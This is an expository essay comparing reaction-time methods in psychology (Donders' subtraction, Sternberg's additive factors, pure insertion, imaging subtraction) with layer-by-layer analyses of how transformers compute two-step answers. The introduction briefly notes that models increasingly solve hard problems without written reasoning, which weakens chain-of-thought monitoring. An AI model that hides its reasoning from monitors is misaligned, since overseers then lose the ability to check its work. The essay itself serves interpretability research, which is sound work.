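# Inferring processing stages: reaction-time methods from psychology and layer studies of neural networks

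## What a processing stage is, and how a language model computes its answer

Mental chronometry is the branch of experimental psychology that uses response times to infer which mental operations people perform, in what order, and how long each takes. Its basic measurement is reaction time, the interval between the appearance of a stimulus (a light, a printed word) and the response to it, usually a key press. Someone who only has to press a key when a light comes on takes roughly 200 milliseconds. Harder tasks take longer, presumably because they require more mental work. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to measure that work by subtracting the time for an easier task from the time for a harder one, assuming that the added operation left the others unchanged. A century later the American psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed instead varying two conditions within one task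 and checking whether their effects on reaction time simply add.

A similar question now comes up about language models, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. A model can often answer at once a question that seems to need two steps, and if there were two steps, they took place inside the network. People design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not specify what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Unwritten steps have also become a practical concern, because monitoring often relies on a model's written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that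 would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models had been about 6 minutes.

Psychologists and network researchers face much the same problem. Both choose the input, see the output, have some measurements of what happened in between, and want to know which operations occurred and in what order. Sternberg (2001) points out in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* that an investigator can observe only measures of a process, never the process itself. The network researcher can record more than the psychologist, since a computer can save every number the network computes. But those numbers are unlabeled, and there are thousands of them at each step. The researcher still has to reduce them to some measure, such as the share of correct answers or the rank of a particular word among the candidates, and then infer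 the operation from that measure, as a psychologist does.

### Stages and the alternatives to them

In Sternberg's usage, stages are functionally distinct operations that occupy non-overlapping stretches of time, and the response comes when all of them are complete. If a task consists of an operation A followed by an operation B, and they take times T(A) and T(B), then

RT = T(A) + T(B).

In the simplest case, a two-stage account of a task means only that there is a moment between stimulus and response with operation A before it and operation B after it. This implies nothing about where in the brain either operation happens.

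Operations that follow one another in this way are serial, and operations that run at the same time are parallel. If the response has to wait for two parallel operations, the total time is the longer of their two times, not the sum. Many real tasks probably combine serial and parallel operations. In the Stroop task, for example, people see a colour word in coloured type, such as "green" in red, and have to name the colour of the type. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, describes an account of this task with two stages, in which people first discriminate the colour and then retrieve and pronounce its name. Word recognition may run at the same time as the colour discrimination and perhaps ends before the naming does.

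In an intermediate case, the operations overlap. B begins before A has finished and works from whatever A has produced so far, as a cook may start frying the first onions while still chopping the rest. Overlapping operations can have distinct functions, but they are not stages because one does not end before the other begins.

These arrangements are hard to tell apart from reaction times alone. In memory-scanning experiments, a person holds a short list in mind and then decides whether a given item was on it. Reaction time grows in a straight line with the length of the list. This would happen if people compared the item with the list entries one at a time, but Dawson's textbook chapter *Cognitive Architectures* (2022) notes that it would also happen if they examined all the entries at once and the search slowed down as the list grew. Sternberg mentions that two processes, A and B, could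 also alternate repeatedly, and an investigator who had only total reaction times could not distinguish this from A followed by B.

### Flow charts and circuit diagrams

A process is an operation that takes place in time, and a processor is the physical part that carries it out. Sternberg attributes a good deal of confusion about stage models to neglect of this distinction, and in particular to mixing up flow charts and circuit diagrams. In a flow chart, the boxes are processes and an arrow means "comes before", so the arrows show an order in time. In a circuit diagram, the boxes are processors and an arrow means "sends information to", so the arrows can form loops.

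In 1984 the psychologist Donald Broadbent described a stage model as a pipeline through which information flows from the senses to the muscles, and concluded that such models leave no room for feedback. Sternberg answered with the example of a person reading a badly printed word. In the first stage, the person interprets the word from a sample of letter shapes and from the context. In the second stage, the person repeats the same kind of analysis on a fresh sample of features, guided by the first interpretation, and revises the reading. The flow chart for this has two boxes with an arrow from one to the other, but the circuit diagram may need only one box, with an arrow from its output back to its input. Stage models can therefore include feedback, because one processor can serve in both stages.

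Serial order doesn't prove that information passed from one operation to the next. When people have to recognise two unrelated words, they may do it one word at a time, and Sternberg thinks it plausible that a single processor handles both, since the job is the same each time. The order would then come from limited capacity, because recognising the second word doesn't require the result of the first. In other tasks, a later stage does use what an earlier one supplies, as when people identify a stimulus and then choose a response. Sternberg calls this relation data-dependence. Finding that two operations happen in different locations wouldn't prove that they happen in serial order either.

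### How a transformer computes the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or fragments of words). An initial step called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The vectors then go through a series of layers, 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3. After the last layer, a final step called the unembedding turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token comes next. To write a longer text, the model appends the new token and repeats the process.

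Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block ("multilayer perceptron", also called the feedforward network). The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each taking information from the vectors at some positions and adding it to the vector at another. Attention heads draw on the current position and all preceding ones, while the MLP block transforms the vector at each position independently (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Any information the last position's vector contains about the rest of the prompt has therefore come through attention.

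Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. If h(l) is the vector at some position after layer l, and A(l) and F(l) are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks there, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + A(l) + F(l).

The vector after layer l is the original embedding plus the outputs of every block so far. Elhage and colleagues called this running sum the residual stream, and most researchers now use that name. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. Researchers say a block "reads" from the stream when it takes its input from there and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output.

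A pair of attention heads gives a simple example of order across layers. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how a head in the first layer writes something to the stream, and a head in the second layer reads it and writes a further result for later layers. Some operations seem to require such a pair. Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers with only attention blocks and found "induction heads", which look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. These heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers. The second head needs information about which token came just before each earlier position, and a head in an earlier layer must first write that information there.

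Elhage and colleagues also connect induction heads with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains a few inputs with their correct outputs, then a new input, and the model supplies the missing output. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same, so whatever it picks up from the examples exists only in the vectors computed during that run.

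### A task in two steps

In-context learning is a convenient way to give a model a composite task, which applies one function to the result of another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) built 15 such tasks in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*. In their main example, the input is "fast" and the correct output is "Slow". The first subtask is to find the antonym, "slow", and the second is to capitalise it. Each prompt contains five solved pairs, such as "good" with "Bad", followed by the query word, and never shows the lower-case antonym as an intermediate step. Another task is to give the first letter of the last item in a list, so "spicy, cowardly, hoop" gives "h". Another is to name a landmark's country in French, so the Cenepa River gives "Pérou".

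If s1 and s2 are the subtasks and x is the input, the answer is s2(s1(x)). Yang and colleagues write this combination as s1 ∘ s2, with the function applied first on the left, the reverse of the usual mathematical convention.

They claim that a model picks up the rule for the first subtask at an earlier layer than the rule for the second. They also claim that it then carries out the subtasks one after the other across its layers, so that "slow" is present in the middle layers before "Slow" replaces it.

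The phrase in their title alludes to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps before giving an answer. In their first claim, "learned" refers to extracting a rule from the examples during a single run, not to training. Applying the rule to the query word is a separate matter, and they test it separately. They hide the examples or transplant activations to test the first claim, and decode each layer into words to test the second.

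Yang and colleagues do not cite the reaction-time literature. But "one after the other across its layers" is a claim about stages, with depth in place of time, so it is fair to hold it to Sternberg's definition. For the claim to meet that definition, there would have to be a layer by which the network has finished searching for the antonym but has not started capitalising.

### What the order of the layers leaves open

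The architecture fixes the order of the layers, but this does not settle the claim, which is about the order of operations. Layer 13 works on a vector that already includes layer 12's output, and at any one position, layer 13 cannot affect layer 12 within the same run.

A 32-layer network that answers "Slow" every time could compute that answer in several ways. Layers 14 to 18 might produce "slow" and layers 20 to 24 capitalise it, which would be two stages. Alternatively, some heads in layer 16 might add a component that favours words meaning "slow", while other heads in the same layer detect that every output in the examples is capitalised and add a component that favours capitalised words. The sum would favour "Slow" without any part of the network having capitalised a word. Twenty layers might also each contribute a little to both operations, which would then overlap from start to finish.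 Or the network might associate "fast" directly with "Slow" in this setting, with no intermediate word.

The residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, makes all of these possible. The heads of one layer run in parallel. Each works with a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate parts without affecting each other. Information stays in the stream until a later block removes it, so a result from layer 5 may go unused until layer 25. Any two layers can communicate this way, however far apart they are. Because the stream is a sum, the order of two contributions doesn't change the total if neither block reads what the other wrote, and the two blocks are then not successive steps even though one comes earlier in the circuit.

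Even the order of the subtasks is uncertain. A network could produce "Slow" by finding the antonym of "fast" and then capitalising it, or by capitalising "fast" and then finding the antonym of "Fast", so the correct answer does not show which order it used. Yang and colleagues define each task with a fixed order but do not assume that the model follows it, so they look inside the network for both possible intermediate answers, "slow" and "Fast".

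The distinction between flow charts and circuit diagrams is harder to apply to a transformer than to a brain. In a brain, time and place are measured separately. In a single run of an ordinary transformer, they coincide, because layer 12 is both a particular set of weights, and so a processor, and a particular moment in the sequence. A researcher who finds that an operation depends on layer 12 has learned something about both where and when it happens, and needs further work to tell which of the two the experiment bears on.

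A layer no longer corresponds to a single moment in the computation when it runs more than once. This happens whenever a model writes out its steps, because it produces "slow" in one run and can then capitalise it in the next with the same layers, much as Sternberg's reader uses one letter-perceiving processor twice. It can also happen before any word appears, because a looped transformer runs some of its layers repeatedly while computing a single token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra has this design. In such a model, "layer 12" could refer to several moments, so a researcher would have to specify which pass they meant.

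An ordinary transformer puts every token through every layer, whether the question is trivial or very hard, so the time it takes to produce one token carries almost no information about the operations involved. Donders measured reaction times, which grew when he made the task harder. To apply the psychologists' methods to a single answer from a network of fixed depth, researchers need a different measure.

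## Subtracting one task from another

Physiologists subtracted response times before psychologists did. In 1850 the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz measured how fast a signal travels along a frog's nerve. He stimulated the nerve at two points, one where it enters the muscle and one further away, and timed how long the muscle took to contract in each case. Only the length of nerve differed, so subtracting the shorter time from the longer gave the time the signal took to travel the extra length.

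Helmholtz could not do this with people, so he stimulated their skin at different distances from the brain and had them respond by moving a hand. In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The speed of mental processes", 1868), Donders objected that the difference between the response times gives the speed of the nerve only if the brain takes equally long in both cases. He compared the brain to a room with three doors. Someone who enters by one of two doors, does a few things inside and leaves by the third is unlikely to take exactly the same time from both entrances.

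In the same article, Donders proposed inserting an extra mental operation into a task and measuring how much longer the response took, a method open to much the same objection. He wanted to know how much of a reaction time is mental. He had first listed twelve steps between stimulus and response, beginning in the sense organ and ending in the muscle, but could estimate only the time for conduction along the nerves. That left less than a tenth of a second for perceiving the stimulus and deciding to respond, and he admitted that his data did not rule out zero.

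### Recognising a vowel and choosing a response

In his first experiment, Donders gave people an electric shock on one foot, and they responded with the hand on the same side. They took about 66 milliseconds longer when they did not know in advance which foot it would be. With red and white lights, the same kind of uncertainty added an average of 154 milliseconds for five people. It added 184 for Donders himself, who noted that he was twice as old as the others.

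Donders put most trust in an experiment with spoken vowels. Two people sat in front of a phonautograph, a device that traces sound vibrations onto a rotating cylinder. One called out a vowel and the other repeated it as fast as possible. A tuning fork vibrating 261 times a second drew a second line on the cylinder, and Donders could count its waves to measure the time between the two voices to about a thousandth of a second.

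The experiment had three versions. In task a, now called a simple reaction task, the second speaker knew which vowel was coming and had only to repeat it when it came. In task b, a choice task, the speaker did not know the vowel in advance and had to repeat whichever one came. In task c, a go/no-go task, the vowel was again unknown, but the speaker responded only to "i" and stayed silent for the others.

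Donders reasoned that in task c he could hold his mouth in position for "i" and then only had to breathe out, as in task a. Task c therefore added recognising the vowel, and task b further added choosing what to say. Subtracting the time for a from the time for c should give the time for recognition, and subtracting c from b should give the time for choice. Donders was the speaker himself and did three series of trials in one evening, ordered so that tiredness would affect the three tasks equally.

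| | From the mean times (ms) | From the fastest times (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Task a, simple | 201 | 170.5 |
| Task b, choice | 284 | 237.5 |
| Task c, go/no-go | 237 | 212.6 |
| c − a, recognising | 36 | 42 |
| b − c, choosing | 47 | 25 |

Donders used the fastest times as well as the means because he thought them the purest values, since a distraction can lengthen a reaction but not shorten it. He averaged the two sets of results and got 39 milliseconds for recognising the vowel and about 36 for choosing the response. These figures are nearly equal only because of the averaging. Choosing takes longer than recognising according to the means, but little more than half as long according to the fastest times.

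Donders relied on his own reactions partly because many other people found task c difficult. They sometimes spoke when they should have kept silent, and he threw out a whole series after one such mistake because the person might not have waited to recognise the vowel on the other trials either.

### The assumptions behind the subtraction

Sternberg sets out three hypotheses that a researcher needs in order to read such a difference as a duration:

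1. People carry out Task 1 by means of process A, which may have several parts.
2. People carry out Task 2 by means of A and a further process B, and A takes as long as it does in Task 1.
3. The reaction time is the sum of the durations of the processes.

It follows that RT1 = T(A) and RT2 = T(A) + T(B), so

T(B) = RT2 − RT1.

The first two hypotheses are theories of the tasks. The requirement that A stays the same is called pure insertion. The third hypothesis, summation, holds if A and B are stages.

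Suppose B takes 60 milliseconds but overlaps with the last 20 milliseconds of A. Subtraction then gives 40 milliseconds. If B instead follows A, but adding B slows A down by 20 milliseconds, subtraction gives 80. Neither error is visible in the data, because the difference looks like a reasonable duration as long as Task 2 takes longer. Sternberg complains that researchers using the method have often assumed the task theories without testing them, even when they could have.

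He describes one way to test them. Suppose a dimmer light slows A and has no effect on B. Dimming the light should then add the same amount to both reaction times, say 30 milliseconds. If it adds 30 to Task 1 and 50 to Task 2, something is wrong, perhaps because A is not the same process in the two tasks. Likewise, a factor that affects only B should change the time for Task 2 but not for Task 1. Varying a factor within a task is also the basis of Sternberg's own additive factors method.

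### Does the rest of the task stay the same?

The subtraction method was a great success at first. *Modern mental chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988) describes how Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first official laboratory of experimental psychology, added a task d. Any of several stimuli could appear, and the person made the same response to each, but only after identifying it. Wundt claimed to have used the four tasks to isolate and measure more than half a dozen kinds of process, including association and judgment. An obvious weakness of task d is that the response is the same whether or not the person has waited to identify the stimulus, whereas people who respond too soon in Donders's task c will make some mistakes.

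In 1893 Oswald Külpe, one of Wundt's students, published a critique that did the method lasting damage. Laboratories were getting very different durations for what should have been the same stage, depending on how experienced people were and how they had prepared. Critics who asked people what they experienced during these tasks came to think that a new task changes the whole performance, from the preparation onwards, rather than just adding a step. Meyer and colleagues also think the results were inconsistent probably because pure insertion failed. Interest in reaction times then declined for half a century. Two standard works of 1951 and 1953 mention them only in passing and do not cite Donders.

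Donders's own article contains evidence of the problem. He repeated the experiment with written vowels instead of spoken ones. In the choice task (b), not knowing which of five vowels to expect added about 170 milliseconds to his reaction time with written vowels and 83 with spoken ones. In the go/no-go task (c), however, recognising a written vowel took hardly any longer than recognising a spoken one. Donders explained that in the go/no-go task he could keep an image of the one relevant letter in mind and check what he saw against it, whereas in the choice task he had to avoid expecting any particular letter. This explanation is sensible, but it means that recognition is a different and faster operation in task c than in task b. The difference b − c then includes the extra time for the slower kind of recognition, so it overestimates the time taken by choice.

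He made a similar observation about the simple task. Someone waiting for a flash of light will also respond, involuntarily, to a sound or an electric shock. A person who knows which response to make is ready to make it to almost any stimulus, unlike someone who still has to find out which response is needed.

In *Premovement Suppression of Corticospinal Excitability Is Modulated by Reaction Time Task Requirements*, Carlsen, Santangelo and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in readiness. Thirty adults did all three of Donders's tasks with the right wrist. In the simple task, they extended the wrist when a box on a screen turned green. In the go/no-go task, the box turned green or red, and they moved only for green. In the choice task, one of two boxes turned green, and they extended or flexed the wrist depending on which one. During the half-second before the signal, the experimenters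 applied a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex, which made a forearm muscle twitch. The size of the twitch indicates how excitable the pathway from the cortex to the muscle is at that moment.

At the start of the half-second, the twitches were equally large in all three tasks, then shrank by similar amounts until 150 milliseconds before the signal. After that they shrank by a further 9 to 14% in the simple and go/no-go tasks, but by less than 1% in the choice task. Carlsen and colleagues think the late drop may reflect a movement that is prepared and close to release, which is possible only when people know which movement they may have to make. Larger drops also went with faster reactions. The motor system was therefore in a different state in the choice task before there was anything to recognise or choose.

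Their reaction times also fit poorly with Donders's account. People took 204 milliseconds in the simple task, 260 in the go/no-go task and 251 in the choice task. Subtracting the go/no-go time from the choice time gives −9 milliseconds for choosing a response. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that choosing makes people faster, but there is no sign of the additional stage either. The draft textbook chapter *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004) mentions other studies in which people were faster in the choice task than in the go/no-go task. It attributes the method's problems mainly to unequal practice, because people become experts at almost any task they repeat, and an expert's time on one task is not comparable with a novice's time on another.

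Another possible explanation is that the go/no-go task already involves a decision about whether to respond. *An Electrophysiological Study of the Insertion of Overt Response Choice* added a choice between two responses to a go/no-go task and timed the parts of the reaction with electrical recordings from the scalp and muscles. With the added choice, identifying the stimulus took the same time, as pure insertion requires, and selecting the response took only slightly longer. Much more of the extra time went into preparing the movement. People were also less prepared before the stimulus and held back less strongly on no-go trials. The paper concludes that pure insertion of a choice "seems impossible", because the go/no-go task already includes a choice between acting and holding back.

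Experiments with words suggest the same. People see a string of letters and decide whether it is a word, then respond either by pressing one of two keys or by pressing a single key only for words. *Advantage of the go/no-go task over the yes/no lexical decision task* reviews studies that analyse such data with the diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. In these analyses, evidence builds up equally fast in both versions of the task, but the threshold and the time spent on everything other than the decision differ. If so, part of the difference in reaction time comes from how much evidence people require before responding, a threshold they have to set in both versions.

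Some researchers have tested pure insertion by examining the response itself. If the last stage, in which the muscles carry out the movement, is the same in all the tasks, people should make the movement in the same way in every task. *Donders's assumption of pure insertion* (Ulrich, Mattes and Miller, 1999) examined the force of the response, and *Unequal motor durations under simple-, go/no-go, and choice-RT tasks* (Danek and Mordkoff, 2011) examined its timing. Danek and Mordkoff used the lateralized readiness potential, a difference in electrical activity between the two sides of the scalp that appears when the brain prepares one hand to move. The interval from the start of this signal to the response was shorter in the simple task than in the go/no-go and choice tasks, which contradicts pure insertion. Miller and Low had found no such difference in a similar experiment ten years earlier.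 Berchicci et al. (2023) suggest that differences in design, such as which hand people used and how uncertain they were about the response, may explain the conflicting results.

Gottsdanker and Shragg reported an experiment in 1985 that supported Donders's subtraction method. People learned which response to make slightly before the signal to make it. If choosing is an inserted stage that lasts 80 milliseconds, learning the response 80 milliseconds early should be just enough to make the choice reaction as fast as a simple one, and learning it 50 milliseconds early should leave the choice reaction 30 milliseconds slower. Pure insertion may well be a good approximation for some pairs of tasks and a poor one for others, but nobody can tell which from the two reaction times alone.

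### Taylor's test with four tasks

Sternberg credits Taylor (1966) with a test that uses reaction times only. It requires two processes, B and C, that the experimenter can insert separately or together. With A and D as the processes common to all the tasks, and some invented durations, the four tasks might look like this:

| Task | Processes | Reaction time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, D | 250 |
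| 1 | A, B, D | 310 |
| 2 | A, C, D | 340 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 400 |

The experimenter can now estimate the duration of B twice, once without C and once with it. If inserting a process leaves the others unchanged, the two estimates should agree:

RT3 − RT2 = RT1 − RT0.

Here both sides are 60 milliseconds. But suppose that having to do both B and C gives a person more to keep in mind, which makes A take 25 milliseconds longer. Task 3 then takes 425 milliseconds. The left side becomes 85 milliseconds and the right side is still 60, so pure insertion does not hold.

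Unlike a single subtraction, then, the test can fail, but passing it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that A takes 20 milliseconds longer whenever B is present, with or without C. Task 1 then takes 330 milliseconds and Task 3 takes 420, so both estimates of B are 80 milliseconds, although B takes only 60. Taylor's test detects a change only if the change depends on the combination of B and C. In statistical terms, it tests for an interaction between two factors, the presence of B and the presence of C.

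### Brain activity in place of time

Brain imaging revived the subtraction method with a different measure. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygenation, which reflect the activity of nerve cells, at thousands of locations in the brain. It can distinguish places a few millimetres apart or less, but its time resolution is on the order of seconds, far too coarse to time an operation that takes 40 milliseconds. Researchers therefore use it to study where an operation happens. In a method called cognitive subtraction, they record activity during two tasks, one of which supposedly includes an additional operation, and subtract one map from the other. They attribute the remaining activity, and the locations where it occurs, to the additional operation.

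The new measure still requires pure insertion. Adding a process must leave both the shared processes and the activity that goes with them unchanged. A researcher who interprets the size of a difference must also assume that the activities of different processes add up at each location, and Sternberg notes that hardly anyone tests this. He adds that inhibitory nerve cells, which quieten other cells, also contribute to the signal, so it could conceivably go up when a process drops out.

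Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argued in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* that pure insertion is false for the brain. They studied object naming with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks brain activity using a radioactive tracer. To name a cup, people must recognise it and retrieve the sound of the word "cup". A subtraction study might compare brain activity during naming with activity during recognition and attribute the difference to retrieving the name. Friston, Price and colleagues instead used a factorial design, which varied recognition and retrieval separately and included every combination of the two. Their main result came from the inferotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is active when people recognise objects. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate this region, but it strongly changed the region's response to objects.

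Invented activity levels with this pattern show what goes wrong with a subtraction:

| | No name to retrieve | Name to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| No object to recognise | 50 | 50 |
| Object to recognise | 54 | 62 |

A researcher who used only the bottom row would find that retrieval adds 8 units and might call this a region for retrieving names. One who used only the top row would find that retrieval adds nothing and might conclude that the region has no part in naming. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 8 − 0 = 8. Taylor's test uses the same calculation, and the result would be zero if pure insertion held.

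Friston, Price and colleagues suggest that the best measure of what a component does by itself is its main effect, meaning its effect averaged over the other conditions. This works well if the interaction is small, but in the table the main effect of retrieval is 4 units, which is not its effect in either row. Their criticism is also specific to brain activity. The durations of two processes could add up in a task where their activations don't, so the inferotemporal result doesn't show that Donders's subtractions were wrong.

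Friston (1998) applied the point to reading in *Imaging neuroscience*. Suppose that a region in the visual part of the brain responds more to words than to strings of letters in a made-up alphabet. This alone wouldn't show that the region is a "word-form area", because people who look at a word also tend to retrieve its sound, even if nobody asks them to. The region might respond to letter strings of any kind, and respond more strongly when other regions are retrieving a sound. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the letters and the retrieval separately. Friston and Price (2001) later argued in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function* that the function of a brain area generally depends on context, and that activity in one area can represent different things at different times.

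Sternberg does not discuss language models, but the same question arises when researchers copy an activation from a run on one task into a run on another, or remove a component and find that others compensate.

### A check that cannot fail

Taylor's test carries over easily to imaging. If A0 to A3 now stand for the activity at one location in the four tasks, the prediction is

A3 − A2 = A1 − A0.

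Reaction times allow one such test for a set of four tasks, whereas imaging allows a separate test at every location. But the test needs all four tasks, and imaging researchers often have only a series of increasingly complex ones. For example, Task 0 has processes A and D, Task 1 adds B to these, and Task 3 adds both B and C, which leaves out the task that adds C without B.

For a series like this, the neuroscientists Michael Posner and Marcus Raichle suggested in 1995 checking whether

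A3 − A0 = (A1 − A0) + (A3 − A1).

Sternberg points out that this equation is an algebraic identity, true of any three numbers. It sounds like pure insertion because it can be read as the total increase equalling the increase due to B plus the increase due to C. But on the right-hand side, A1 is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and leaves A3 − A0. If the activity levels were 50, 7 and 912, the left side would be 912 − 50 = 862, and the right side would be (7 − 50) + (912 − 7) = −43 + 905 = 862.

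The reason is that the series contains only one estimate of C's effect, A3 − A1, which comes from tasks that both include B. If B and C interact, that estimate includes the interaction. To separate it out, a researcher would need to measure C's effect without B, which requires the missing Task 2. Similarly, the distance from the first town on a road to the third is always the sum of the two parts, but that sum doesn't show whether the second part would be as long from a different starting point.

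### Looking for what several subtractions share

In 1997 Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed cognitive conjunction, a method that keeps the subtractions but relies less on any one of them. The researcher chooses several pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in the process of interest, but the pairs are otherwise unlike each other. To study how people retrieve names, for example, one pair might be naming pictures and merely looking at them, and another might be reading words aloud and merely looking at them. The researcher then looks for regions where every pair shows a difference of about the same size.

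Suppose retrieval raises one region's activity by 6 units with pictures and 5 with words, and another's by 8 with pictures and 0 with words. The conjunction would include the first region and leave out the second. An advantage of this method is that no single baseline has to be perfect. Naming a picture may differ from looking at it in several ways, such as moving the mouth or paying closer attention, but each extra difference does no harm as long as some other pair of tasks in the set lacks it.

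Conjunction only partly answers the criticism of pure insertion. It identifies activity that stays much the same across contexts, and by design it leaves out regions whose contribution depends on context, such as the inferotemporal region in the 1996 experiment. A conjunction of the subtractions with and without objects would miss that region. Conjunction also shares a weakness with Taylor's test. If naming anything aloud makes people more alert, and alertness increases activity in some visual region, that region will show the same increase in every pair, and researchers using conjunction would wrongly conclude that it retrieves names.

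### What differences between tasks can show

Sternberg's criticism applies to task comparison in general, not only to subtraction. Suppose an imaging study gets an ideal result, in which Task 1 differs from Task 0 in only one region. The researcher concludes that people perform Task 1 using processes A, B and D, with B in that region. But the data would look the same if people performed Task 1 with a single process that used one more region than the process for Task 0. The experiment did not test the division into A, B and D, which came from the researcher's theory of the tasks. It also did not show that B can be changed without changing A, which Sternberg requires of distinct processes.

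Double dissociations are a stronger kind of task comparison. In the simplest case, damage to one part of the brain impairs Task 1 and leaves Task 2 intact, while damage to another part does the reverse. This rules out the possibility that one task is harder and so suffers first from any damage. Sternberg cites Dunn and Kirsner (1988), who argue that researchers can conclude that each task has its own process only if each kind of damage affects just one process and performance on each task reflects just one process. Researchers seldom know whether either condition holds, since this is usually what they are trying to find out.

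The second condition is especially hard to meet in research on memory. Psychologists had hoped to find some tasks that depend only on conscious memory and others that depend only on unconscious memory, but most tasks probably involve both. In 1991 Larry Jacoby devised a pair of tasks in which both kinds contribute, but in different ways. People study a list of words and are later given the beginnings of words to complete. In the inclusion task they may use any word that comes to mind, but in the exclusion task they must avoid words from the list. A word from the list should turn up in the inclusion task if either kind of memory produces it, but in the exclusion task only if unconscious memory produces it and the person does not consciously remember it from the list.

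Sternberg calls this a division method because it involves probabilities that multiply rather than durations that add. Let u and c be the probabilities that unconscious and conscious memory succeed. If the two are independent, the probability of not producing a list word in the inclusion task is (1 − u)(1 − c), and the probability of producing one in the exclusion task is u(1 − c). Dividing the first by the second removes c and leaves (1 − u)/u. Suppose people fail to produce a list word on 30% of inclusion trials and produce one on 20% of exclusion trials. The ratio is 1.5, so u is 0.4. The two percentages add up to 1 − c, so c is 0.5. The calculation still depends on a form of pure insertion, because it assumes that u and c are the same in both tasks. It also assumes that the two kinds of memory are independent, which other psychologists have disputed.

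In research on sleep deprivation, comparing different tasks has led to a different conclusion from varying factors within one task. Lack of sleep impairs performance on a very wide range of tasks, and Dinges and Kribbs (1991) compared tasks and concluded that sleepiness affects all cognitive functioning. Sanders and colleagues (1982) varied several factors within one task and found that lack of sleep seemed to slow the identification of the stimulus but not the choice of response. Both sets of observations could be correct. Every task that psychologists can measure may involve some perception, in which case a purely perceptual problem would impair performance on all of them.

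## Varying two factors within one task

Sanders, in *Reaction processes*, dates the revival of stage theories to the late 1960s, when psychologists realised that nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis by experiment. Sternberg proposed a way to test it in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). He varied the difficulty of parts of a single task instead of comparing two tasks.

Suppose people have to name a digit. The experimenter can make the digit harder to recognise by scattering dots over it, or make the response harder to choose by asking for an unfamiliar one. Anything the experimenter varies in this way is a factor, and its settings are its levels. If people go through the same operations in every condition, only faster or slower, the experimenter hasn't inserted an operation and so doesn't have to assume pure insertion. In the additive factors method, the experimenter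 checks whether the effects of two factors on mean reaction time add.

### Why the effects add

Take a task with two stages, A and B. Factor F changes how long A takes and leaves B alone, and factor G does the reverse. This is selective influence, and it means that

RT(F, G) = TA(F) + TB(G).

If the experimenter changes F from level F1 to level F2 and keeps G where it was, reaction time changes by

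[TA(F2) + TB(G)] − [TA(F1) + TB(G)] = TA(F2) − TA(F1).

The term for B cancels, so F has the same effect at every level of G. Changing both factors gives

[TA(F2) + TB(G2)] − [TA(F1) + TB(G1)] = [TA(F2) − TA(F1)] + [TB(G2) − TB(G1)],

which is the effect of F plus the effect of G.

Real durations vary from trial to trial, so researchers work with means. The derivation still holds because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even if the two durations are correlated, as they would be if people were slower at everything on some trials. If the durations are independent, their variances also add, which Sternberg could test separately.

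With invented mean reaction times in milliseconds, an experiment might give this result:

| | Familiar response | Unfamiliar response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 400 | 460 |
| Degraded digit | 440 | 500 |

Degrading the digit adds 40 milliseconds with either kind of response, and the unfamiliar response adds 60 with either kind of digit, so together they add 100. The interaction is (500 − 460) − (440 − 400) = 0. If the reaction time with a degraded digit and an unfamiliar response were 520 milliseconds instead of 500, degrading the digit would add 60 milliseconds with the unfamiliar response and 40 with the familiar one, an interaction of 20. Factors that have no stage in common should have additive effects, so a researcher who accepts that the task consists of stages would conclude from this interaction that both factors influence at least one common stage.

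The arithmetic is the same as in Taylor's test, but here every cell of the table contains all the processes. As a result, the method does not measure how long a stage lasts. Degradation adds 40 milliseconds, but the stage itself might take 50 milliseconds or 350. At best the effect sets a lower limit, since a stage lengthened by 40 milliseconds must last at least that long.

The test also depends on the scale of measurement. Pachella (1973), in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, points out that rescaling the data can create or remove many interactions. Converting the four reaction times in the table into speeds, in responses per second, would make the interaction nonzero. Pachella argues that there is no reason to rescale reaction time, because the operations take up real time. Percent correct, by contrast, stands in for something else, such as the amount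 learned, and a stretched version of the scale might do as well. Sternberg adds that additive effects on a transformed measure, such as the square root of reaction time, would be evidence of separate processes only if there were a plausible mechanism by which their contributions would add on that scale.

### Comparing a digit with a memorised set

Sternberg reported an experiment in *Two operations in character recognition* (1967) whose results include both an interaction and a nearly additive case, although he still described the analysis as an elaboration of the subtraction method. Twelve students memorised a set of one, two or four digits. A digit then appeared for 44 milliseconds, and they pulled one lever if it belonged to the set and another if it did not. In some blocks of trials, a checkerboard pattern covered the digit.

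As in other memory-scanning experiments, reaction time grew in a straight line with the size of the set, s:

RT = α + βs.

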